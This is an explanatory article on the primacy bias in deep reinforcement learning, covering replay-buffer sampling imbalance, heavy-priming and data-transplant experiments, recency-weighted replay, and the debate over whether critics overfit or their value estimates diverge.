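# Primacy bias and overfitting to early data in deep reinforcement learning

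## How replay-based agents learn, and what the primacy bias is

In deep reinforcement learning, the primacy bias is an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. Overfitting means fitting a limited set of data, including its chance patterns, so closely that predictions about other data get worse. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named the effect and showed that excessive early training can stop an agent from improving. They also showed that re-initialising part of the agent's network while keeping its stored data often gets it learning again. Agents built to learn from little data are most at risk because they train on each piece of experience many times.

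### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes this interaction as a loop. At each step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a number r called the reward, and arrives in a next state s′. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy.

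*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's third chapter, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

A good robot does well over time and not just on the next step, so the usual quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

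r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At γ = 0.9, a can collected ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one collected now. Discounting also limits the return an agent can get. If no single reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a network that predicts a return of several thousand must be wrong.

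The prediction is the value estimate, or Q-value. Q(s, a) estimates the discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

### Training one estimate on another

Most of the agents in this literature learn their value estimates by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each transition the agent compares its old estimate Q(s, a) with a target:

r + γQ(s′, a′)

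a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state. Suppose the robot's battery is high and its estimate for searching is 6. It searches, finds two cans (r = 2), and the battery drops to low. The policy would recharge in that state, and the estimate for recharging is 8. With γ = 0.9 the target is 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, so the old estimate was 3.2 below the target. A learning rate of 0.25 closes a quarter of that gap, which raises the estimate to 6.8.

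Part of that target is a real reward and the rest is the agent's own estimate. Using an estimate this way is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn at every step without waiting for later rewards. It also passes errors from one estimate to another. If the estimate for recharging had been a wildly wrong 80, the target would have been 74, and the error would have carried over to the estimate for searching. Some agents use n-step targets, which add up n observed rewards before falling back on an estimate. These targets rely less on the estimate, but they are noisier because the rewards over those n steps vary by chance.

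In a task as small as the robot's, the estimates fit in a table, and updating one entry doesn't change the others. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network whose weights are shared across all states, so an update that raises one prediction also changes many others. Nikishin and colleagues regard the primacy bias as specific to deep reinforcement learning.

Sharing weights creates another problem, because every update to the network also changes its training targets. Many agents therefore compute the targets from a target network, a second copy of the value network whose weights lag behind those of the first. This slows the feedback between estimates and targets but does not remove it.

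An agent with only a few possible actions can compute Q for each and take the action with the highest value. A robot joint accepts any force within a range, so an agent controlling one can't compute Q for every action. Actor-critic agents solve this with two networks, a critic that estimates the values of actions and an actor that outputs an action. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimated values, so if the critic's estimates are bad, the actor soon learns to choose bad actions.

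### The replay buffer and the replay ratio

Replay-based agents store every transition in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. This lets them reuse old experience instead of discarding each transition after one use, which matters when experience is slow or expensive to collect. The replay ratio, which some papers call the update-to-data (UTD) ratio, is the number of gradient updates the agent makes per environment step. Raising it makes fuller use of the data but risks overfitting to what is already in the buffer. A ratio of 1 is a common default. Nikishin and colleagues also ran agents at 32, and in extreme tests at 128 and 256.

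*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the primacy bias to the buffer filling one transition at a time, which causes training to sample early transitions more than late ones. If an agent keeps every transition, makes one update per step and draws 100 transitions at random for each update, each stored transition appears in the batch at step t an average of 100/t times. In total, a transition from step i appears about 100 × ln(T/i) times by step T. After a million steps, the transition from step 1,000 has appeared about 690 times on average, and the one from step 500,000 about 69 times. At a replay ratio of 32, both figures are 32 times larger.

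Although no single batch favours old data, early transitions are sampled more often in total because they are in the buffer longer and, above all, because they are there when it is nearly empty. The transition from step 1,000 is sampled 69 times by step 2,000, while the network is still new and has little else to train on.

### The agents and the tests

Most of the evidence from 2022 comes from three agents. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and DrQ are both actor-critic methods. SAC earns a small bonus for keeping its actions varied and usually learns from compact readings such as joint positions. DrQ learns from raw images and trains on slightly shifted copies of them. SPR, which plays Atari games, has no separate actor and picks the action with the highest value estimate. It also trains its network to predict its own future internal representations. In these experiments, SAC and SPR kept their whole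 history in the buffer, while DrQ kept only the latest 100,000 transitions because memory was limited.

SAC and DrQ are tested on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks in which simulated bodies must run, hop or balance, with scores from 0 to 1,000. SPR is tested on Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 steps (about two hours of play) in each of 26 games. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human player.

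Results on such collections vary a lot between games and between runs, so researchers often report the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of all scores. In the comparison by Nikishin and colleagues, plain SPR has a mean of 0.578 on Atari 100k but an IQM of 0.380, because very high scores in some games pull the mean up.

### The definition, and how it differs from forgetting

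Nikishin and colleagues define the primacy bias as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". They call the definition wide-ranging and acknowledge that the bias has several causes and harmful effects. The definition also attributes the damage to overfitting. An observer can see an agent stall after heavy early training, but showing that overfitting caused the stall requires separate evidence.

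Unlike a network trained on a fixed data set, a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data. An agent that has overfitted acts badly and so collects poor experience, which makes the overfitting harder to undo. In the most extreme demonstration, an agent that made 100,000 updates on its first 100 transitions had still not recovered after almost a million more. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a plain-language summary from Mila, the Montreal institute where the work took place, distinguishes the agent's behaviour, which is stored in the networks, from its experience, which is stored in the buffer. On this account, the problem is in the networks, and the experience is worth keeping.

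The primacy bias is the opposite of catastrophic forgetting, a better-known failure in which training on new data erases what a neural network learned from old data. Under the primacy bias, early learning persists and interferes with new learning. The usual remedies for the two problems also conflict. Mixing old data into training, as a replay buffer does, protects against forgetting but keeps the agent training on its first transitions.

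One network can suffer from both. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images where some classes were far more common than others, then continued with reinforcement learning. The more imbalanced the first phase was, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes. When they kept training on the rare classes, its performance on the common ones declined. They use the term "primacy bias" more broadly than it was used in 2022, since "initial experience" here is a whole earlier phase of training and there is no replay buffer. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) similarly extends the term to the order in which a model is trained on different datasets.

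### Where the name comes from

In psychology, a primacy effect is the outsized influence of what a person encounters first. Nikishin and colleagues cite several human studies, including Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), which they date to a 1961 printing. Asch read two groups six adjectives describing a person. A group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and a group of 24 heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings. Most of the second pictured someone whose difficulties held back his abilities, and they interpreted even "impulsive" and "critical" more negatively. Asch thought the first words set a direction and listeners interpreted the later words to fit it, so he did not attribute the difference to position alone.

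Evidence for the effect is mixed. *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) found a small effect across five experiments with 2,882 participants. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) found none when 1,395 people judged real videotaped behaviour, and judgements from later situations tracked the overall impression more closely than judgements from early ones.

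A second line of research on people is closer to reinforcement learning. In *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013) analysed an experiment in which 200 students chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons, in blocks of 100 choices. The safe button paid a fixed sum, and the risky one paid a high or a low sum at random, with roughly the same average. Students whose first risky choice paid well later chose the risky button 47% of the time, compared with 31% for those whose first risky choice paid badly. The gap lasted to the hundredth choice.

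Shteingart and colleagues then fitted a simple value-learning model, in which each payoff moves an estimate part of the way towards itself. With arbitrary starting estimates, the model predicted 40% in both cases. It matched the students only when the first payoff set the starting estimate outright. (They call this step "resetting", but it has nothing to do with re-initialising a network.)

The analogy between people and machines is imperfect in at least one important way. Much of the students' effect appears to come from avoidance. A student who starts with a bad payoff tries the risky button less, so they have fewer chances to find out that it is as good as the other. When Shteingart and colleagues simulated players who could also see what the unchosen button would have paid, the gap was 5 percentage points, compared with 16 in the real data. Missing data of this kind was not the main problem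 in the 2022 experiments, where a fresh agent could learn well from a failed agent's buffer.

First experiences also don't have an equally lasting effect on everything people learn. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) varied the odds that 382 participants first encountered in a gambling task and found no lasting effect. In another experiment, with 390 participants, they varied the range of payoffs. Extreme payoffs changed how people chose when they came at the start, but not when they were introduced later.

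### Reward, value estimates and the agent's values

Values are easily confused with rewards. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto distinguish the reward signal, which defines the goal of the problem, from values, which are predictions of future reward. The designer fixes the reward function at one point per can. The robot learned its estimate of 6.8 for searching, and that estimate can be wrong. Re-initialising the critic erases the estimate but leaves the reward function unchanged.

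In everyday speech, an agent's values are what it cares about, or at least, for a machine, what it pursues, including in situations unlike its training. The reward function and the estimates don't determine these values. Suppose that during training every can stood in the kitchen. A robot that heads for cans and a robot that heads for kitchens would earn the same reward, and we could tell them apart only in an office with cans outside the kitchen. Large errors in the estimates also need not change what a robot does. If every estimate were too high by 1,000, the actions would still rank in the same order, and the robot would make the same choices.

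Nikishin and colleagues measured the effect of the primacy bias mainly by return, which is how much reward the agent collected. A low return can come from a robot that is clumsy at collecting cans or from one that has learned to go after something else.

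## Experiments on early overfitting and the role of the replay buffer

### Heavy priming

Nikishin and colleagues tested whether overfitting to one small batch of early data could disrupt everything an agent learns afterwards. They trained SAC on quadruped-run, a DeepMind Control Suite task in which a simulated four-legged body has to run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. A second agent with identical settings first collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on them, which they call heavy priming, and then trained normally. (Some later summaries wrongly give the number of updates as 100.) The primed agent never recovered, even after collecting and training on almost a million new transitions.

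This shows that even a large amount of new data does not always correct early overfitting. By the end of the run, the 100 priming transitions made up about one ten-thousandth of the buffer. At a common batch size of 256, only about one batch in 40 would contain any of them. The agent still performed badly while training almost entirely on other data, so the cause had to be either the effect of priming on the networks or the quality of the new data.

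The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training does similar harm. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that no practical agent trains this way, and a later replication found slow recovery instead of none. The original result also doesn't prove that overfitting caused the damage, since 100,000 updates on 100 transitions could distort a network in other ways, such as by inflating its value estimates.

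Nikishin and colleagues also repeated heavy priming with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that is a standard remedy for overfitting. They tried 11 strengths of the penalty, from 0.00001 to 1, on both the actor and the critic. None helped, and the returns were almost identical to those without a penalty. They take this as evidence that resets deal with the primacy bias better than common regularisers do. But it also adds to the doubt that ordinary overfitting is the main problem, because we would expect the same result if the main problem were something else.

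### A fresh agent with the failed agent's data

A primed agent acts badly, so it might fail simply because the new data it collects is useless. Nikishin and colleagues tested this on the same task with a less artificial agent, which had no priming phase but made 9 updates per step. It performed poorly. They then trained a newly initialised agent of the same kind, starting with the failed agent's data in its replay buffer. Over 10 runs, the new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible on the task.

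The first agent therefore didn't fail for lack of usable data. The fresh agent did well with the transplanted data at the same replay ratio, so 9 updates per step isn't too many for SAC on this task.

However, the transplant gave the fresh agent new weights and also let it skip the period when the buffer is nearly empty. Its first batches came from the failed agent's whole history rather than from a handful of transitions. Both differences fit the primacy bias explanation, in which heavy training on a few early transitions caused the failure, but the experiment can't show how that training affected the failed agent's network. The fresh agent also kept collecting its own data, so the inherited buffer was good enough for it to start learning well but may not have been enough for it to finish learning the task.

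### Rewards in the buffer and nothing learned

DrQ, the agent that learns from images, also failed in one run on a version of cartpole. In this task, the agent has to swing a pole upright by moving a cart along a track, and it earns nothing until the pole is up. DrQ's returns stayed near zero, but when Nikishin and colleagues looked through its buffer by hand, they found that about 2% of its trajectories (attempts at the task from start to finish) had reached the goal. The low returns therefore weren't due to the agent never finding the reward. With periodic resets, DrQ learned a near-optimal policy.

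TD learning makes this kind of failure possible. When the reward is 0, the target is γQ(s′, a′), so a critic that outputs 0 for everything matches it exactly. Such a critic's only errors come from the rare transitions with a reward. In a batch of 256, about five transitions would come from successful trajectories, and not all of those would be rewarded. Nikishin and colleagues describe the critic as collapsing to a degenerate solution because it trains mostly on its own outputs.

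The agent in this run had found the goal and stored that experience, so exploration was not the obstacle. The run is weaker evidence about the role of early data, because nobody varied how much the agent trained on its first transitions, and sparse rewards might cause the same collapse later in training. It is also a single run, although Nikishin and colleagues report that they did not cherry-pick it and that such failures are frequent.

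### How often uniform replay draws each transition

The failed quadruped agent and its replacement trained on much of the same data, but only the failed agent received it one transition at a time, so it started learning from early transitions before later ones were available.

The earlier estimate of that head start, for one update per step and batches of 100, extends to any replay ratio R and batch size B. If the agent keeps every transition and samples uniformly, each one can expect R·B/t draws at step t, so by step N the expected total for transition i is

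R·B·(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ R·B·ln(N/i)

Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in exact form in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, writing the sum as H_N − H_(i−1), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

The table shows the formula's results for an agent with R = 1, B = 256 and N = 1,000,000. Its figures and the other worked numbers below are illustrative calculations, not experimental measurements.

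| Transition | Expected draws by step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,770 |
| 10,000 | 1,180 |
| 100,000 | 590 |
| 500,000 | 177 |
| 900,000 | 27 |

Each transition is drawn 256 times on average, but every transition after about the 368,000th is drawn less often. The first fraction x of the data receives x(1 − ln x) of all training draws, so the first tenth gets about 33% and the last tenth about 0.5%.

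The calculation assumes that the buffer never discards anything. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) explains that a typical buffer is circular, meaning that it holds a fixed number of transitions, often a million, and drops the oldest to make room for the newest. With a buffer of that size, the assumption holds for runs of up to a million steps. In a longer run, the imbalance disappears for later data. Once a buffer of capacity C is full, each new transition stays for C steps and receives R·B/C draws per step, or R·B draws in total. Only the transitions that arrived while the buffer was filling receive more.

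### Why unequal exposure is not enough

Over the whole run, transition 1,000 gets about 65 times as many draws as transition 900,000. This difference may not explain the primacy bias by itself, because most of the extra draws happen early in the run. At step 1,000,000, every stored transition has equal weight in the loss that the agent is minimising, and a uniform batch of 256 contains about 26 transitions from each tenth of the data.

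A network that could still fit new data would therefore catch up. It would fit the early transitions first, and once it predicted them well, drawing them again would change little. It would lag only on the newest data, and only temporarily. In this example, a transition that arrived 10,000 steps ago has been drawn fewer than three times, but it will be drawn more.

The formula also has no term for the task, so the same R, B and N give the same imbalance for a simulated cheetah and a simulated humanoid, yet the damage varies a great deal. When Nikishin and colleagues ran SAC at 32 updates per step, it consistently succeeded on cheetah-run without resets, while on hopper-hop and humanoid-run resets raised its performance well above its earlier level. R also cancels out of any comparison between transitions, so the first tenth of the data gets 33% of the draws at every replay ratio, including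 a ratio of 1, where SAC gained nothing from resets.

Unequal exposure does lasting harm only if something else stops the network from catching up. The network might lose its ability to fit new targets, errors in its value estimates might compound, or the agent might collect worse data.

### From a poor policy to poor data

An agent's policy determines what data it collects next, so a poor policy can make the data worse. A simulated quadruped that has learned to throw itself on its back will mostly collect transitions of lying there. The critic learns little about running from these transitions, so the actor gets no better guidance and the next batch of experience is just as poor. Nikishin and colleagues argue that early overfitting compounds in this way, and that its consequences should be much more drastic than those of early examples in supervised learning.

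The loop would explain why a modest early error can grow. It would also explain some of the variation between tasks, since an agent that runs badly may still find useful experience by chance in one body but never in another.

The transplant, however, limits how much the loop can explain, because a fresh network learned quickly from the data the failed agent had collected at 9 updates per step. Poor data may have slowed that agent, but its network also failed to learn from data that was good enough. In that case at least, the problem seems to have started in the network, with the loop making it worse.

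Nikishin and colleagues think the loop can also help the agent. After a reset, the agent makes better use of its stored data, so it acts better and collects better data for later updates. This fits the runs in which SAC surpassed its earlier level. Those runs don't show how much of the improvement came from better learning and how much from better data. Separating the two would require agents that differ in their early training but receive the same stream of experience afterwards.

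### Sampling recent data more often

If over-exposure to early data causes the damage, agents should do better when they sample that data less. Researchers had reasons to try this before anyone described a primacy bias. *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic* (2019) introduced Emphasizing Recent Experience (ERE), which makes SAC sample more heavily from recent transitions and orders its updates so that old data doesn't overwrite what the agent has learned from new data. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes combined experience replay, which puts the newest transition in every batch, and corrected uniform experience replay (CUER), which lowers a transition's priority each time the agent draws it, so that the agent favors transitions it has drawn less often.

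Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, base a more recent method on a theory that starts from how new data gets diluted as a buffer grows. Suppose an agent has fitted its value estimates as well as it can to k − 1 episodes and then adds one more. The gradient (the correction that training applies to the weights) averages to zero on the old episodes because the fit is already at its best. Only the new episode contributes to the average gradient, and its influence is scaled by its share of the buffer, 1/k, which is a thousandth when the buffer holds 1,000 episodes.

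Wu and colleagues' formula has a second term because old transitions also produce gradients when their targets move, and bootstrapping constantly moves the targets. They get the 1/k result by removing this term, which is strictly correct only for the last step of an episode, where there is no later reward to estimate.

Diluting the newest episode's weight to 1/k would be right if all episodes were equally relevant, but Wu and colleagues argue that they aren't. They derive a bound on how far an agent falls short of the best policy, which depends on errors along the paths that the current policy and the best policy take, but not on errors along the paths of abandoned policies.

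Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, gives each transition a weight that falls with age:

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

The agent draws transitions in proportion to these weights. For SAC, T is 80,000 steps and w_min is 0.1, so a new transition has a weight of 1, one that is 40,000 steps old has 0.5, and everything older than 72,000 steps has 0.1. In a buffer of a million transitions, the newest 72,000 would supply about 30% of each batch, compared with 7% under uniform sampling. The agent would still draw each older transition about three-quarters as often as it would under uniform sampling.

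On humanoid-run, one of the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, SAC averaged a return of 190 with uniform sampling and 229 with Sample Weight Decay. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 for Sample Weight Decay. The method also beat uniform sampling on this task by 17% to 30% at 1, 2 and 5 updates per step, with the largest gain at 5. Wu and colleagues report improvements for two other algorithms, on five simulated-robot tasks and three Atari games.

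They also ran the reverse test, giving old transitions more weight than new ones, and SAC did worse than with uniform sampling. So the direction of the weighting matters, and a stronger bias towards old data makes learning worse, as the exposure account predicts.

Steeper decay rules scored below the uniform baseline, with 187 for exponential decay and 133 for quadratic. Wu and colleagues conclude that forgetting too aggressively makes learning unstable, but their grid search results are hard to reconcile with this. Linear decay over only 20,000 steps scored between 218 and 241, even though it cuts the weight of old data faster than a quadratic rule over 80,000 steps would. Something other than steepness may have lowered the quadratic rule's score.

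### What the gains say about exposure

These results show that favouring recent data can help, but not that it does so by preventing early overfitting, and the timing suggests otherwise. When a buffer holds only 2,000 transitions, every sample must come from them, however they are weighted. Under Sample Weight Decay, their weights would all be between 0.975 and 1, so sampling would be almost uniform and the agent would train on its first data about as heavily as without the method. Wu and colleagues measured how well the networks could still learn and found that the method helped in the middle and late stages of training. This is more consistent with reducing dilution than with preventing overfitting in the first few thousand steps.

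In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) challenge the exposure account more directly. Their sampler makes each transition slightly more likely to be drawn than the one before it, so in a full buffer the newest is about 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest. They compared it with uniform sampling at different replay volumes, the number of transitions an agent replays per environment step (R·B in the formula above). On 13 simulated-humanoid tasks, they cut the replay ratio from 2 to 1/16 and, in a second set of runs, the batch size from 256 to 16. The less the agent replayed, the more recency weighting helped. At the standard high volume, on a benchmark of 20 tasks, the gain was only 1.2%.

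This conflicts with the exposure account, which predicts that agents that replay the most suffer most from early data and so should benefit most from a correction. Korniak and colleagues attribute the pattern to how soon an agent samples its new data. With a buffer of a million transitions and a replay volume of 512, an agent draws a new transition about five times in the next 10,000 steps, even with uniform sampling. At a volume of 16, it doesn't draw most new transitions even once in that time, so which ones it picks matters much more.

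Recency weighting also produced large gains where early data was not sampled more often than later data. In large parallel simulations, many copies of the environment feed one buffer, and the total number of draws per transition can be almost the same throughout training. On 29 humanoid tasks of this kind, recency weighting made learning up to 1.35 times as fast. Since there was no excess of early draws to correct, the benefit most likely came from recent data being more relevant to the agent's current behavior.

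With heavy replay, Korniak and colleagues found almost no gain from recency weighting, while Wu and colleagues found their largest gain. Differences between the tests could contribute to this disagreement. The result at 5 updates per step comes from a single task, and the two groups used different versions of a network design called SimBa. Korniak and colleagues used the later version, which has extra normalisation to keep training stable. Recency weighting may be more helpful for a network that is losing its ability to learn than for one with built-in protection, but neither group tested this.

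How an agent favours recent data also matters. Korniak and colleagues compared three samplers whose draws were equally recent on average. Their own sampler, which spreads its draws over the whole buffer, did best, followed by uniform sampling from only the latest 300,000 transitions. ERE, which concentrated its draws the most, did worse than uniform sampling from a million transitions. Old data evidently still has some use, so it is probably not just a source of harm.

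CUER tests the exposure account better than any of these, because it directly evens out how often each transition is drawn. Kang and colleagues tried it in their agent, Forget and Grow, which already uses resets and adds layers to its critic during training. Their usual sampler, ER Decay, shrinks a transition's weight by a fixed percentage per step until it reaches a floor of 0.1. On four tasks, ER Decay gave the best results. Prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large prediction errors, also helped clearly. CUER helped only marginally, and in some cases not at all. If unequal draw counts were the main problem, evening them out should have helped more, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only four tasks with three runs each.

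Kang and colleagues nevertheless argue that exposure matters even in agents with resets. Older transitions still get far more draws however often the agent resets, they say, so resets alone can't cure the primacy bias. They are counting draws over the life of the buffer, but a re-initialised network has not been trained on the draws made before its reset. Suppose a network is reset at step 800,000, with the replay ratio of 10 and batch size of 256 from their experiments. By step 1,000,000, it has been trained on each of the first 800,000 transitions about 570 times and on transition 900,000 about 270 times. The ratio is roughly two to one, and there is no difference between the oldest transition and the 800,000th.

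They support the claim with maps of the critic's error across the buffer, which show higher errors on recent transitions late in training, even with resets. A critic that hasn't yet trained on those transitions many times could produce the same pattern without any bias towards early data.

SPR, the Atari agent, uses prioritised replay, which should lower the priority of early transitions once the network predicts them well. Nikishin and colleagues list such sampling among the possible ways to reduce the primacy bias, yet SPR still benefited from resets, so prioritised replay doesn't remove everything that a reset removes. This may be because an early transition whose outcome depends on chance can keep a large error, and so a high priority, indefinitely.

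DrQ kept only its latest 100,000 transitions, so by its first reset, at 200,000 steps, it had already discarded the first 100,000. Resets still improved its performance. Any harm from those first transitions could persist only in the networks' weights and in the data the networks later collected.

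## Overfitting or diverging value estimates

If a reset gets an agent learning again, something was wrong with its weights. Researchers disagree about whether the critic had overfitted or its value estimates had diverged, growing far beyond any return the agent could obtain.

The two accounts make different predictions about transitions the agent has already trained on. An overfitted critic should be accurate on those transitions and inaccurate on new ones, whereas a diverged critic is badly wrong about both.

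### Testing for overfitting with held-out transitions

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, adapted a standard test from supervised learning. They measured the critic's TD error (the squared difference between its estimate and the target) on transitions the agent never trained on, and called this the validation TD error. If the error falls on the training data but rises on the held-out data, the critic is learning something that doesn't carry over to new transitions.

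Most of their analysis uses SAC on fish-swim, the DeepMind Control Suite task where they found heavy updating hurt performance the most. Returns fell as they raised the replay ratio from 1 to 3, 9 and 20 updates per step. They tested three other explanations before turning to overfitting.

One explanation for why heavily updated agents do worse was that they act badly and so collect poor data. To test this, Li and colleagues saved all the data from one successful agent, which used periodic resets, and replayed it in its original order to new agents that never acted for themselves. These agents all received the same data at the same time, but those with higher replay ratios still did worse, so poor data collection can't be the only cause. However, the setup also removes a safeguard, because an agent that never acts can't try an action it overvalues and find out that it is bad.

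Another explanation was that the data changes as the policy changes, and the network can't adapt fast enough. Li and colleagues shuffled the saved data before replaying it, so that its mix stayed the same throughout training. Higher replay ratios still did harm. This also bears on the term "primacy", because after shuffling, an agent's first transitions come from every stage of the original run, including the skilled ones. The harm therefore doesn't depend on early data coming from an unskilled agent. It could still depend on how little data there is at the start, since the agents still received transitions gradually.

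The third explanation was that the critic overvalues actions missing from its data. Li and colleagues measured the Q-gap, which is the critic's average value estimate for the actions the policy would choose minus its average for the actions in the data. On fish-swim, the Q-gap stayed about the same while returns fell. On some other tasks it did track returns, so they concluded that unseen actions contribute to the problem but don't fully explain it.

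The validation TD error matched the failures better. On fish-swim, raising the replay ratio from 1 to 9 lowered the error on the training data and raised it on the held-out data, which is the usual sign of overfitting. At 20 updates per step, the training error no longer followed this pattern. Li and colleagues then tested each measure as a way to pick the best of the four replay ratios. For each measure, they chose the agent with the lowest value and ranked its return from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Picking at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

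| Measure used to pick the agent | Average rank on fish-swim | Average rank on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Estimates minus actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Q-gap | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Validation TD error was clearly the best guide on fish-swim. Across the seven tasks, it led the next-best measure by only 0.09, with standard errors of about 0.05 on each figure, so the evidence for it comes largely from one task.

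Li and colleagues also trained several agents on one shared buffer, each with a different regulariser (a technique meant to reduce overfitting), and usually let the agent with the lowest validation TD error choose the actions. Over 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 out of 7, compared with 3.60 for the best single regulariser. Choosing by Q-gap came last, at 4.96. On fish-swim, choosing by training TD error instead favoured the agent with no regulariser and led to worse performance.

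Validation TD error is useful, but Li and colleagues say it can't establish overfitting by itself. Its target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, so it measures whether the estimates agree with each other, not whether they are correct. For example, if the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, the error is zero when the estimates for the current and next states are 10.9 and 10, but also when they are 991 and 1,000. The second pair is far too high if 1 is the largest reward, because no return could then exceed 100. In practice, a diverging critic's estimates also tend to disagree with each other, so divergence can raise the validation error too.

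### Value estimates that explode on familiar data

Nikishin and colleagues had already reported a case of divergence in 2022. In one run on walker-stand, where a simulated two-legged body has to stay upright, DrQ's critic severely overestimated the value of actions, and the agent's returns stayed near zero. They described such divergence as "essentially unrecoverable by standard optimization", because the estimates had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. With resets, DrQ learned a near-optimal policy. Nikishin and colleagues treated divergence as one of several failures that resets can fix, not as the main explanation for the primacy bias.

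In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argue that divergence is a major cause. They repeated the heavy-priming experiment with SAC on finger-spin, a simpler task in which a simulated finger must spin an object. Each agent collected 1,000 random transitions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally, with five runs for each number of updates.

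During priming, the value estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. Hussing and colleagues measured them on the state-action pairs the agent was training on, where an overfitted critic should have been accurate. More priming produced larger estimates and lower returns afterwards.

The agents could recover, but it took a long time and a lot of new data. In many runs, longer priming only delayed the start of learning. This contradicts the strongest reading of the 2022 result, that heavy priming permanently prevents learning, though Nikishin and colleagues used a harder task and a tenth as many transitions. Some of the agents in the later experiment also got stuck after their value estimates fell suddenly from very high to very low. Hussing and colleagues suggest that the agent in the original experiment may have failed this way.

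Priming is an artificial worst case, so the researchers also looked at ordinary training on humanoid-run with 32 updates per step. Value estimates again diverged on the training data, and the critic's loss became very large. In the five runs they plotted, divergence began at different times, not only near the start. They conjecture that it depends on how well the data covers the possible states and actions, rather than on how much experience the agent has. If so, "primacy" is a misleading name for at least some of these failures, since they can start long after the agent collects its first data.

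### How one bad estimate spreads

Hussing and colleagues think divergence starts with actions that the agent has never tried. The action a′ in the target r + γQ(s′, a′) comes from the current policy and may not be in the buffer. The critic therefore has to estimate the values of untried actions, and some estimates will be too high. Training then pushes the actor towards the overvalued actions, which puts the inflated estimates into more targets. During priming, the agent collects no new data that could correct them.

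*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which SAC's buffer contained actions from only part of the range, leaving out a region with one of the rewards. The critic overestimated the value of actions outside the data even when the agent had little incentive to vary its actions. With a stronger incentive, the policy sampled those actions more often, and the critic's estimates kept rising.

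An inflated estimate would do limited harm if it affected only one transition. But with shared weights, raising Q(s, a) towards an inflated target can also raise Q(s′, a′), which inflates the next target further. A simplified model shows when this feedback gets out of control. Let e be the error in the next state's estimate. Training passes γe of it to the current estimate. Let κ be how strongly a change in the current estimate moves the next state's estimate, so that κ = 1 means they move by the same amount. After one round, the next state's error is

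e′ = γκe

The error shrinks if γκ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, about 37% of the error is left after 100 rounds. With κ = 1.05, the error grows by 3.95% each round, so it is about 48 times as large after 100 rounds and more than 100,000 times as large after 300.

In real networks, κ differs between pairs of states and changes during training. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, provide evidence of this from very wide critics without normalisation. They stopped a run when its critic's loss or estimates exploded. A constant κ would make the estimates follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the curve bent downwards in all 72 exploding runs they checked. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, extending the early growth as a straight line predicted the explosion a median of 32,000 steps too soon.

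Bu and colleagues ran 64 agents on Walker2d with identical settings and different random seeds, and the value estimates of 31 exploded within 80,000 steps. The agents' estimates started close together, and those that grew faster by step 15,000 tended to explode sooner. Ranking agents by their growth up to that step put 78% of comparable pairs in the right order on Walker2d and 98% on another task, Ant. The model correctly predicts that faster growth goes with earlier explosion, but not when the explosion happens.

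### The role of the optimiser

Adam, the optimiser that SAC normally uses to turn gradients into weight changes, seems to make the feedback worse. It keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Hussing and colleagues suspected the average of squares because it grew along with the value estimates during priming.

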